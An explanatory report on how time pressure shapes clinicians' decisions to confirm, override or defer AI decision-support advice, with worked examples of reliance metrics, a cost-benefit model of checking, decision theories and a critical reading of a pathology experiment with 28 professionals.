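# How time pressure shapes clinicians' decisions about AI advice, and how to simulate it

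## What does a clinician choose between when an AI system gives advice?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians advice about a patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a warning about a drug. Many newer systems rely on AI models that learned the task from examples. Hospitals seldom let such a model decide alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the danger of errors in medicine and to unsettled law on who is responsible for a machine's mistake. The advice therefore affects the patient only if a clinician acts on it, and the clinician usually has too little time to check it fully. Psychologists and computer scientists study how this lack of time affects the decision. Some also build simulated clinicians, programs that stand in for the human user, to test a system before real staff use it.

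Take a pathologist with a full tray of slides. One slide comes from a tumour whose DNA the hospital wants to sequence, and the laboratory needs to know the tumour cell percentage: the share of all cells in the sample that are cancer cells. Direct sequencing needs at least 25%. If the true share is lower and the pathologist puts it too high, the test can miss a mutation that is there, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would give a better answer but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates differ a good deal. This pathologist looks at the slide and thinks 20%. Beside the image, an AI system shows 40%. (Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 pathology professionals a task of this kind; the figures here are invented.)

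She can confirm the advice by entering 40% and moving on to the next slide. This counts as confirming whether she re-examined the tissue first or only glanced at the number, and the hospital's records will usually look the same in both cases. She can override the advice by entering a different figure, such as 20%. With other systems, overriding means choosing a different diagnosis or dismissing an alert. Or she can defer by setting the slide aside for a proper cell count or asking a colleague to look at it.

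*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a simulation of psychologists who receive AI advice about depression and trauma, uses the same three actions and treats them as mutually exclusive and as covering every response. This is slightly too simple, because a deferred slide comes back, perhaps at the end of the shift, and someone then has to confirm or override. Some answers also fall between confirming and overriding. If the pathologist changes the AI's 40% to 30%, she has overridden its number, but both figures are above the 25% line, so the laboratory will go ahead exactly as if she had confirmed. Anyone who counts actions therefore has to settle beforehand whether "the decision" is the number or the side of the line it falls on.

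Writers on human–AI decisions use "defer" in two nearly opposite ways. It can mean postponing a decision or accepting the AI's advice, which is the same as confirming it. Cenacchi and colleagues mean postponement, since their psychologist defers "when uncertainty persists". This report uses only that meaning from here on.

### Right and wrong uses of advice

Each of these actions can be right or wrong. For simplicity, suppose the only question is whether a sample lies above or below 25%, so rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. The table covers 100 invented slides, and the pathologist defers none of them.

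| | Advice followed | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Right decision (70 slides) | Wrong decision, good advice lost (10 slides) |
| **Advice wrong** | Wrong decision, overreliance (8 slides) | Right decision, AI error caught (12 slides) |

The override rate is the share of all advice that clinicians override, which is 22 of 100 in this example. A hospital can calculate it from its logs without knowing which advice was correct. But the rate combines the 12 slides on which the clinician caught an error with the 10 on which she rejected good advice, so a department could halve its override rate and be worse off. The rate can also include deferrals, because the algorithm that Cenacchi and colleagues publish flags every action except confirming as an override, even a decision to wait.

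Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, which here is 8 of 20 slides, or 40%. To calculate it, researchers need a trusted answer for every case so they can tell which advice was wrong. Even then, the AI may not have caused all 8 mistakes, because the pathologist might have made some of them unaided.

Negative consultation is a narrower measure that deals with this problem by counting only the cases in which a clinician changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. Researchers can identify these cases only if they record a judgement made without the AI. Suppose that on 5 of the 8 slides she had been right at first, and on the other 3 she had already made the AI's mistake herself. Rosbach and colleagues divide the number of negative consultations by all decisions made with AI support, which would give 5 of 100, or 5%. One could instead divide by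 the 17 slides on which she started out right and the AI was wrong (the 5, plus the 12 on which she kept her correct answer), because a negative consultation was possible only on those. The rate would then be 29%.

So the same pathologist, on the same slides, scores 5%, 29% or 40%. The 5% also depends heavily on how good the AI is. It would fall if the AI made fewer wrong suggestions, even if she were just as easy to mislead. A change from right to wrong also doesn't prove that the advice caused it, because estimates by eye vary from one look to the next, and someone whose estimate is close to 25% will sometimes cross that line without any advice.

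The 8 wrong decisions in the table may be errors of commission, in which someone adopts wrong output without examining it critically. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, if the software also marked the cells it classifies as cancer but left out a small cluster in one corner, a pathologist who looked only where the marks were would miss that cluster. Both kinds of error can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Only errors of commission can appear in the table, because a study that counts responses to advice doesn't detect cases where there was no advice to confirm or override.

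### How far advice moves an estimate

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree instead of sorting it into followed and not followed. Write I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate. The weight of advice is then

(F − I) / (A − I)

The pathologist started at 20%, saw the AI's advice of 40% and entered 30%, which gives (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the advice. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. A negative value means that she moved away from it, and a value above 1 means that she went past it.

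The formula has two awkward spots. If the advice happens to equal the initial estimate, it divides by zero. And values outside the range from 0 to 1 are a nuisance in averages, so many researchers replace them with 0 or 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide how strongly people reacted. For most of their own analysis they use a normalised form, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022:

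|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. For the pathologist this gives |30 − 20| / (|30 − 40| + |30 − 20|) = 10/20, again 0.5. The two formulas agree whenever the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, because the two distances in the denominator add up to the distance from I to A. Outside that range they give different results, as the following values show for the same initial estimate of 20% and advice of 40%.

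| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised form |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.67 |

A pathologist who drops from 20% to 10% because she distrusts the system gets the same normalised score as one who moves up to 25%, because the formula uses absolute values and so ignores the direction of the change. The score can also mislead when the advice matches the initial estimate. If she had started at 40%, seen advice of 40% and then entered 45%, her score would be 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5. That looks like moderate reliance, but the advice gave her no reason to move at all. An average near 0.5 may therefore include a fair amount of variation unrelated to the advice.

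Researchers can also rearrange the first formula as F = (1 − w)I + wA, where w is the weight of advice. The final estimate, F, is then a weighted average of the clinician's own estimate, I, and the AI's, A. Researchers can fit the two weights to hundreds of estimates at once by regression, which keeps the direction of the change and never divides by zero. But because the clinician and the AI assess the same slide, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate the influence of one from that of the other.

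A high weight of advice can be sensible. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them cancels part of both errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as roughly the rational weight for independent, well-meant advice, and about 30% as what people typically give it. But the weight does not measure whether the move helped. If the true tumour cell percentage is 22%, the pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line and her move to 30% took her across it, so a moderate weight of 0.5 was still a negative consultation. If the true percentage is 28%, the same move corrected her decision.

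### Deadlines, queues, interruptions and fatigue

The phrase "time pressure" is loose as well. Studies use it for situations that leave a clinician with quite different options.

A deadline limits the time for one case. Rosbach and colleagues imposed one, a ten-second countdown, on half of their slides. A pathologist working under a countdown gains nothing by finishing early, because she cannot use the spare seconds on a harder slide.

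A pathologist working through a queue of slides has no fixed time limit for each one. Every extra minute on one slide leaves less time for the others or for her evening, and she decides where to save time. She might rush through the easy slides to study the one that worries her. She can also defer a slide, which saves time now but adds to tomorrow's work, whereas an experiment that asks for a number within ten seconds may not allow deferral at all. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in clinical practice typically comes from the volume of cases rather than fixed countdowns, so their participants may not have behaved quite as they would at work. The same caution applies to any experiment with a timer.

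When a phone call interrupts a pathologist halfway through an estimate, she has to find her place again afterward. She may have had plenty of time in total, but her own half-formed impression may be gone, while the AI's number is still on the screen. Fatigue can also affect her when time isn't short, because by the eightieth slide of the day she may have too little attention left to use the time she has. A longer deadline would help someone who is racing a countdown but would do very little for someone who is tired.

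Time pressure means having less time than one would choose to take, so strictly only deadlines and queues count. Interruptions and fatigue reduce what a clinician can do in the time available. In a hospital, all of these tend to occur together because a heavy workload (many tasks, or difficult ones, competing for the same person) produces them all, so it is hard to tell from hospital records which one changed a decision. An experiment can separate them, but its conditions are less like those in a hospital.

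### Settling for good enough

Theories of such decisions usually start from the work of the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to theories in which people work out the value of every option and pick the best, because he saw no evidence that anyone does this in choices of any complexity. He proposed instead that a person examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, which is called satisficing. A house seller, for instance, sets a price, accepts the first offer above it, and lowers the price if good offers are slow to come. The wider idea, that people decide as well as their limited information and powers of calculation allow, is bounded rationality, a term Simon introduced in 1957 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He argued from everyday observation and chess and did not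 discuss clinicians, but his theory implies that their decisions depend heavily on which option they meet first. A screen that shows 40% beside an unexamined slide largely determines which option that is. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when all the options, outcomes and odds are known, but can do better when they are not. A pathologist with a full tray is mostly in the second situation, because she rarely knows how often this AI is wrong on slides like this one or how much time the rest of the tray will need.

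## How much checking is worthwhile when time is short?

If the pathologist knew how often the AI is wrong, and how much a minute of her time would help the patients whose slides are still waiting, she could work out whether a slide is worth checking. The calculation needs six quantities, and the example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | chance that the advice is wrong | 0.10 |
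| d | chance that a check catches wrong advice | 0.6 |
| f | chance that a check overturns right advice | 0.02 |
| H | harm of a wrong decision, in arbitrary points | 100 |
| t | minutes that a check takes | 2 |
| λ | value of one minute to other patients, in the same points | varies |

If she confirms without checking, her decision is wrong whenever the advice is wrong, so the expected harm is e·H. If she checks, she can still go wrong by missing the AI's error, with probability e(1 − d), or by talking herself out of right advice, with probability (1 − e)f. The expected harm to this patient is then [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]·H, and the other patients lose λ·t while they wait. Subtracting one from the other, she should check if

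[e·d − (1 − e)·f]·H > λ·t

With the example values, the AI is wrong on 10 of 100 slides, and she catches 6 of those errors. It is right on the other 90, but she changes 1.8 of those answers to wrong ones. Checking prevents a net 4.2 wrong decisions per 100 slides, a gain of 4.2 points per slide. Each check takes two minutes, so checking is worthwhile only while λ is below 2.1 points per minute. She should check every slide on a quiet afternoon and none when enough patients are waiting, even though neither her accuracy nor the AI's has changed.

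Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach the same rule by another route. Their decision maker either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone, and accepts if

P_AI ≥ P_H − (cost of effort)/(γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the human are right, γ is the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. In the example P_AI is 0.90 and P_H, the chance that the pathologist is right after a check, is 0.942. The difference is the same 0.042, γ + β plays the part of H, and the cost of effort is λ·t. So someone who would do better by thinking can still have good reason to accept the machine's answer, even with perfect information about both. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance too, but they mean following the AI where one's own judgement would have been better, which is broader than following advice that is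 wrong.

They also tested whether changing the payoff affects behaviour. Their 180 participants classified distorted photographs, a task that needs no expertise, so this is evidence from laypeople. A baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving an image correctly without the AI, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. That bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. When the bonus applied to every image, participants sacrificed accuracy to pursue it. People seem to weigh effort against reward, but the experiment varied the reward, not what participants lost by taking longer.

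### More accurate advice leaves less for a check to find

If the AI improves until it is wrong on only 2% of slides, and the pathologist checks no better or worse than before, then on 100 slides she catches 1.2 of the 2 errors but changes 1.96 of the 98 right answers to wrong ones. The gain from checking is [0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.02] × 100 = −0.76 points per slide, so checking does harm on average, even without counting her time.

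The gain reaches zero where e = f/(d + f), which is about 3.2% here. Below that error rate, telling her to check everything makes the department's results worse unless she also becomes less likely to overturn right advice. So f matters more as AI systems grow more accurate, yet few people think about it when they ask for a human in the loop. d may also fall below 0.6, because the errors that remain in a very good system may be the ones that look right to a pathologist too. Checking would then lose value faster than the formula implies.

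Even a good AI can be worth checking if its rare errors are grave, and its average error rate doesn't show how grave they are. The rule gives every wrong decision the same harm, but some errors are far worse than others. Suppose that at e = 0.02 each error a check would catch does 500 points of harm because it leads to the wrong cancer treatment, while overturning right advice still does 100. The gain becomes 0.012 × 500 − 0.0196 × 100, or about 4 points, and checking is worthwhile again up to a λ of about 2.

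The rule also leaves out who is accountable for the result. A pathologist who signs a report may check a slide to protect herself even when checking doesn't help the patient, or may confirm the system's advice because agreement looks easier to defend. And the rule treats each slide as if it had no effect on the next. Holstein and colleagues warn that human expertise may gradually erode when people follow wrong advice. If so, leaving slides unchecked will lower d by next year, and the calculation for each slide omits that harm.

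### Why no one can apply the rule exactly

A pathologist doesn't know e. To estimate it, she would have to check many slides thoroughly and learn the true answer for each, which routine work seldom provides. If the true rate is near the break-even point of 3.2%, she should expect about three errors in 100 slides, but she could easily see one or five by chance. Checking 100 slides at two minutes each would take more than three hours, and a software update could make the estimate obsolete.

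The pathologist knows λ even less well. It depends on who is waiting, how ill they are and whether a ten-minute delay would affect them, and she never meets most of these patients. Trying to find out would take time she is trying to save.

She can quickly notice whether the AI's figure surprises her. Suppose her first glance puts a slide on the correct side of the 25% line 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 slides in 100, and the AI will be wrong on 8 of those, so e is 31% for these slides. Where they agree, e is only 2.7%. With d and f as before, a check after disagreement is worth making up to a λ of about 8.5, while a check after agreement does slight harm. Looking again only when the number surprises her is a crude rule, but it gets most of the benefit. It requires her to glance at the tissue before she sees the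 AI's figure, and it works less well if she and the AI tend to get the same difficult slides wrong.

### What extra minutes buy

The calculation so far assumes that a check has a fixed length and quality, but in practice people check less well when they hurry. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) tested the size of this effect in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, using literature searches instead of AI advice. They recruited 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses in Australia, 109 people in total. The participants first answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, such as whether nicotine replacement suits a patient who had a heart attack two days earlier. They then answered the same questions again using a search engine for medical articles, with 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search and a countdown on the screen.

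The researchers based these limits on an earlier study in which clinicians took 6.1 minutes on average. After each question, participants rated whether they had had enough time, and the researchers grouped the answers by that rating.

| Time pressure, as participants rated it | Questions | Right before search | Right after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 580 | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Medium | 475 | 35.4% | 54.9% |
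| Low | 598 | 36.1% | 64.7% |

Searching raised accuracy by 28.6 percentage points when people felt they had plenty of time and by 10.3 when they felt rushed. The article's abstract gives 32% and 6%, which do not match the article's own counts. Participants under high pressure corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones, so pressure lowered d and raised f. The counts also give lower bounds on d, since at least 15% of wrong first answers became right under high pressure and at least 45% did under low pressure.

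The comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment of time limits suggests. A hard question can make someone both feel rushed and answer wrongly, so part of the gap may come from the questions rather than the time limit. No group answered twice without searching, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. Most participants were students. The three professions showed similar patterns, but 24 practising clinicians are too few to support firm conclusions.

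If the result carries over to checking AI advice, a hurried check could be worse than none. Suppose a busy pathologist cuts her check from two minutes to one, and d falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while f rises from 0.02 to 0.04. With an error rate of 10%, the gain is [0.03 − 0.036] × 100 = −0.6 points, compared with 4.2 points for the full check. She would do better to check half of the slides properly and confirm the rest without checking.

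### Faster, less, or differently

People under pressure do not necessarily cut back in that way. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes three responses to time pressure: people work through the same information faster, use less of it and concentrate on what matters most, or switch to a simpler strategy. A pathologist might scan the whole slide at double speed, study one typical region, or stop estimating and check only whether the AI's figure looks plausible.

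Payne and colleagues treated the choice of strategy as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. In their model, a person picks the strategy s with the highest A(s) − c·N(s), where A is the strategy's accuracy, N is the number of elementary mental steps it needs (such as reading a value or comparing two values), and c is the accuracy the person would give up to avoid one step. They programmed ten strategies and ran them on thousands of random choice problems, scoring accuracy from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for weighing everything. When the program stopped every strategy after 50 steps, the accuracy of weighing everything fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one set of problems, because the strategy often ran out of steps before it had looked at all the options. The accuracy of a cruder strategy, which throws out every option that falls short on the most important feature and then moves to the next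 feature, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

They then watched students choose between gambles whose payoffs and odds were hidden behind boxes on a screen. With a 15-second limit, 16 students opened 16.7 boxes per problem instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. The students also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They moved towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time, as the cruder strategies require, but this shift was small and statistically borderline. With a milder limit of 25 seconds, another 10 students sped up and perhaps became a little more selective, but showed no change of strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people speed up first, then become selective, and change strategy only when neither is enough. The evidence for that order is a comparison between two small groups of students playing for less than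 ten dollars.

There is at least a hint that clinicians become more selective under time pressure. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of 34 general practitioners in Greece who, when pressed for time, asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly. Those doctors had no AI. Clinicians whose screen already shows an answer can accept it in almost no steps, so they may switch strategies sooner than students choosing between gambles.

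A deadline and a queue also call for different adjustments. *When time is money* (1996) studied pressure from the cost of delay, which λ represents. Its participants mostly adapted well, but when delay was costly, those who aimed for accuracy earned less than those who aimed to save effort. They apparently kept thinking after it was no longer worth the delay, and a conscientious pathologist with a long queue could do the same.

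### Theories of a limited mind

Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough. Two later theories accept the limits he described but still define an optimal decision, by weighing the time and effort of thinking against its benefits.

Resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out, takes human thinking to be the best use of limited mental resources. In symbols, out of all the procedures m that a brain can actually run, the person uses the one with the highest

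E[value of the resulting decision − cost of running m]

where E is the average over the situations that the person meets. Because of that average, a resource-rational pathologist does not need to solve the checking rule afresh for every slide. A habit such as looking again after a surprise can be the best available procedure even though it fails on some slides, if working out the exceptions would cost more than they are worth.

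Rational inattention comes from economics and concerns what a person looks at more than how she thinks. People can't process all the information in front of them, but they can choose what to attend to, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain. The person chooses her attention to maximise

E[value of the decision] − κ·I

where I is the amount by which looking reduces her uncertainty and κ is the price of attention. Time pressure raises κ. This is more flexible than a choice between one fixed check and none, because she can look a little, or look only for one kind of error.

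Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, applied the theory to people who receive a machine's prediction. In the article's *Electronic Companion*, Boyacı and colleagues derive a formula for a choice between two answers, where a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If μ is the chance, before looking, that one answer is right, the person ends up choosing that answer with probability

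p = μ/(1 − exp(−1/κ)) − (1 − μ)/(exp(1/κ) − 1)

or always, if the formula gives 1 or more. Take a pathologist who believes that the advice is right 90% of the time, and let the answer be "confirm":

| Price of attention κ | Advice confirmed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Her confirmation rate hardly changes at first, while her overreliance rises from 6% to 74%. A hospital that tracked only how often staff confirm could miss nearly all of this change. She stops looking when κ exceeds about 0.46, or about 0.26 if she believes the advice is right 98% of the time.

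Pressure does not always reduce effort in this theory. Boyacı and colleagues find that a machine's input can make people think harder, and that this happens when they are most constrained, as they are under time pressure or when multitasking. In the formula, for example, someone who is already 90% sure of an answer doesn't look when κ is 0.5, but input that cuts her confidence to 60% makes looking worthwhile.

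In the same theory, advice that is never wrong can lead to worse decisions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, describe a patient who has a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which treatment is worth 3 points, a 30% chance of a mild one, for which it is worth 1, and a 60% chance of one for which treatment is harmful and worth −3. Without AI, the clinician investigates, and her decisions are worth 0.364 points on average before her effort is subtracted. Then an AI system tells her, without error, whether the patient has the severe condition. If so, she treats. If not, she expects treatment to do more harm than good, and further tests no longer seem worth the effort, so she sends the patient home. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, because she treats none of the patients with the mild condition. She is better off herself, because she saves effort worth 0.244 points.

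Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible conditions. Judging whether a sample lies above or below 25% fits that description, but many diagnoses involve more than two possibilities. The proof also assumes that the clinician knows exactly how reliable the AI is, which a real clinician doesn't, so it offers little reassurance in practice.

### The cheapest action on the screen

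All of this theory concerns the price of looking. On a real screen, each action has a price too. Write L(a) for the expected harm of action a and t(a) for the minutes it takes, including any checking and any reason the software makes her type. A clinician who counts time as a cost picks the action with the lowest

L(a) + λ·t(a)

When λ is small, the choice depends mainly on expected harm. As λ grows, the time each action takes matters more, and eventually the choice is always the quickest action, whatever the AI has advised.

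If tumour software fills in the AI's percentage, the doctor might be able to confirm it with one click but have to type a reason to enter a different figure. This extra step, known as friction, makes overriding slower, so time pressure should produce more confirming. With a drug-interaction warning, the doctor may be able to override the advice by dismissing it with one click, while following it means cancelling the order and finding another drug. If dismissing the warning takes no time and has an expected harm of 3 points, and changing the drug takes one minute and has an expected harm of 1 point, the doctor should change the drug when λ is below 2 and dismiss the warning when λ is above 2. Time pressure should therefore produce more overriding in this case. Where a "decide later" button is the quickest option, it should produce more deferring.

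The hypothesis is that time pressure favours whichever action takes the least effort on the screen. None of the experiments described above tests this. It would count against the hypothesis if pressure made clinicians confirm more even where overriding was quicker. Time may also be a poor measure of effort, because a quick override can feel burdensome if a senior colleague will question it tomorrow. Evidence for the hypothesis would not show that clinicians weigh the effort of each option, since someone who simply clicks the nearest button in a hurry would behave the same way.

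The time an action takes must also include the time for what follows it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models using an AI system separately from checking it, and counts correcting a wrong answer as part of the work of checking. The pathologist who finds that the AI's 40% is wrong still has to decide on the correct figure. That makes a check look like more work before she starts, probably most of all on difficult slides.

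### Can any choice be made to look rational?

A sceptic will object that such theories can explain anything. λ must have been above 2.1 if a pathologist confirms without looking, and below it if she checks every slide. Someone who picks λ after seeing the behaviour can call any behaviour rational and learns nothing from doing so. Supporters of these theories recognise the danger. The abstract of *Resource-rational analysis* opens with the difficulty that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, starts from the related problem that ordinary records of choices mix up what people want with what they perceive. A click on "confirm" looks the same whether the pathologist trusted the AI, missed its error or wanted to finish sooner.

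The answer is to measure the costs separately, before looking at the choices. Payne and colleagues did this by counting each strategy's steps in a simulation before comparing the efficient strategies with what students did. A hospital could time every on-screen action, estimate e, d and f from slides with trusted answers, and work out λ from the waiting list and the harm from delay. The rule would then predict the workload at which this pathologist stops checking, and her behavior could prove it wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, record reviews and searches alongside final decisions for much the same reason.

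This answers the objection only in part. Boredom and fear of blame also affect how much checking is worthwhile, and they can't be measured with a stopwatch. A researcher who has to estimate their influence from behaviour can do so on one set of cases, then test the same estimate on another set with a longer queue or a different screen. If the estimate has to change each time to fit the data, the objection holds.

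## Does a time limit make people follow AI advice more?

The most direct evidence from clinicians comes from one experiment with 28 pathology professionals, which three papers analyse. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted the correct answers that participants abandoned after wrong advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied cases in which the pathologist and the AI erred in the same direction. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues measured how much the AI's figure shifted participants' estimates towards it. The three papers share the same people, images and estimates, so their findings are not independent evidence.

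### Ten seconds per image

Twenty-five of the participants were pathologists, two were residents and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They first estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 tissue images on their own. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with an AI system's estimate beside each one. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers varied which half this was between participants, but kept it the same for each participant in both rounds.

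The advice came from a working detection model that the researchers had trained on images from only one of their three sources. The model was highly accurate on about half of the test images but made large errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit of ten seconds because their fastest pilot participant took that long on average. A bar at the top of the page shrank and changed colour, and the software blurred both the tissue and the AI's advice after three quarters of the time. Participants could still enter a figure after the countdown ended, so the limit restricted how long they could look more than how long they could think.

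| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Mean error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on AI, normalised score from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in the negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance in the negative consultations | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The AI made estimates more accurate on average. Without it, the countdown lowered pathologists' accuracy by about 1.7 points. That drop is statistically significant only because Rosbach and colleagues tested for a change in one direction (p = 0.045; a two-sided test would give 0.09). With the AI, the drop was half a point and could easily be chance.

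The rise in reliance is the best-supported result about the countdown (p < 0.01). When Rosbach and colleagues recalculated it for the 2026 paper without the cases in which all three figures were identical, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The rise is modest. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20 points from the AI's, a reliance of 0.55 instead of 0.49 moves her final answer 1.2 points closer to the AI's.

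Pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 cases. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and introduced one in 38, even though the AI's advice reduced the average error.

### What "no change" can bear

The rate of negative consultations was 6.8% with the countdown and 6.8% without it. It is tempting to conclude that a time limit doesn't make clinicians any more likely to abandon a right answer, but the sample is too small for that. If every decision counts as independent, the 95% interval on the difference between the two rates is

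±1.96 × √(2 × 0.068 × 0.932 / 280) ≈ ±4.2 percentage points

The results are therefore compatible with the countdown raising the rate from about 7% to 11% or lowering it to 3%. The decisions are not independent, because each person made 20 of them and everyone saw the same 20 images. That probably widens the interval, although comparing people with themselves may partly offset this. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

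Reliance could also rise without noticeably increasing the count of negative consultations, because an extra 1.2 points will rarely move an estimate across the 25% line.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent, because the mean error in the negative consultations was 8.4 points larger with the countdown. They report this difference descriptively, without a significance test. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7 points, and there were only 19 cases in each condition. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval on the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points, so chance could explain the difference.

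The proposed explanation, that hurried pathologists relied more on wrong advice, is also too weak to account for the difference. Reliance in these cases rose by 0.07. For that rise to add 8.4 points of error, the pathologist's and the AI's estimates would have to be 120 points apart, but the scale stops at 100. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that something else differed between the two sets of cases, such as how wrong the AI was on the images.

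### A hurried first estimate can look like reliance

In their 2026 paper, Rosbach and colleagues also used regression to estimate how heavily pathologists weighted their own earlier estimate and the AI's when giving a final one. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the pathologist's estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48. Pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was further from the truth than their own, though less strongly. The researchers fitted the two conditions separately and did not report a test of the difference between the two AI weights.

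Part of this shift may have nothing to do with the AI. The pathologists had also hurried their first estimates of these images, and a hurried estimate is less likely to match the one the same person makes two weeks later. Suppose the AI shows 40% and a pathologist ignores it completely. With plenty of time, she estimates 20% in the first round and 24% in the second, so her normalised reliance score is 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2. In a hurry, her two estimates vary more, say 14% and 26%, and her score rises to 12/(14 + 12), or 0.46, even though the AI still had no influence on her.

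The regression has a similar problem. If the first estimate is noisier, it predicts the second less well, and the regression shifts some of its weight to the AI's figure because both depend on the same tissue. Unaided errors grew only from 13.6 to 15.3 points, so noise may explain only part of the rise. Another unaided round would have shown how far estimates drift without advice.

The paper on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes, has a related difficulty. Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the final answer was more than five points off and the pathologist, the AI and the final answer all erred in the same direction. In these cases, final answers were closer to the AI's figure when the pathologist's initial estimate had been closer to it. The final distance from the AI grew by about 0.65 points for each point of initial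 distance without the countdown, and by 0.56 with it. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that the pressure seemed to weaken it, perhaps because automation bias became dominant.

But the same pattern would appear in someone with no confirmation bias at all. If a person always gives advice the weight w, then F = (1 − w)I + wA, and subtracting A from both sides gives

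F − A = (1 − w)(I − A)

Her final distance from the AI is always 1 − w times her initial distance. Factors of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44, so the apparently weaker confirmation bias may be the same rise in reliance, measured by the remaining distance instead of the weight on the AI's advice.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce their result, so they ran a further check. Among mistaken estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 when it was close to the pathologist's own and 0.43 when it was more than 15 points away. This is better evidence that pathologists favour advice that agrees with them. However, the check did not compare estimates with and without the countdown, so the effect of time pressure on confirmation bias remains unknown.

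Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown. In the 2026 analysis, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or 0.18 in total between people with under five years and people with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest group, so the 0.18 difference is uncertain. The participants were also volunteers from the researchers' own network, and they judged images without the clinical information they would have at work.

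### How often clinicians follow wrong advice anyway

The 7% is within the range found in other studies of medical advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, in which the rate of negative consultations ranged from 6% to 11% across several specialties, so even a rise to 11% under the countdown would have been within the usual range. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice from decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. That increase is relative to clinicians' ordinary error rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 7%.

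Such rates depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong on only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 0.2% of all readings, about a thirtieth of the rate in the tumour-cell experiment, but 10% of the readings on which the AI was wrong.

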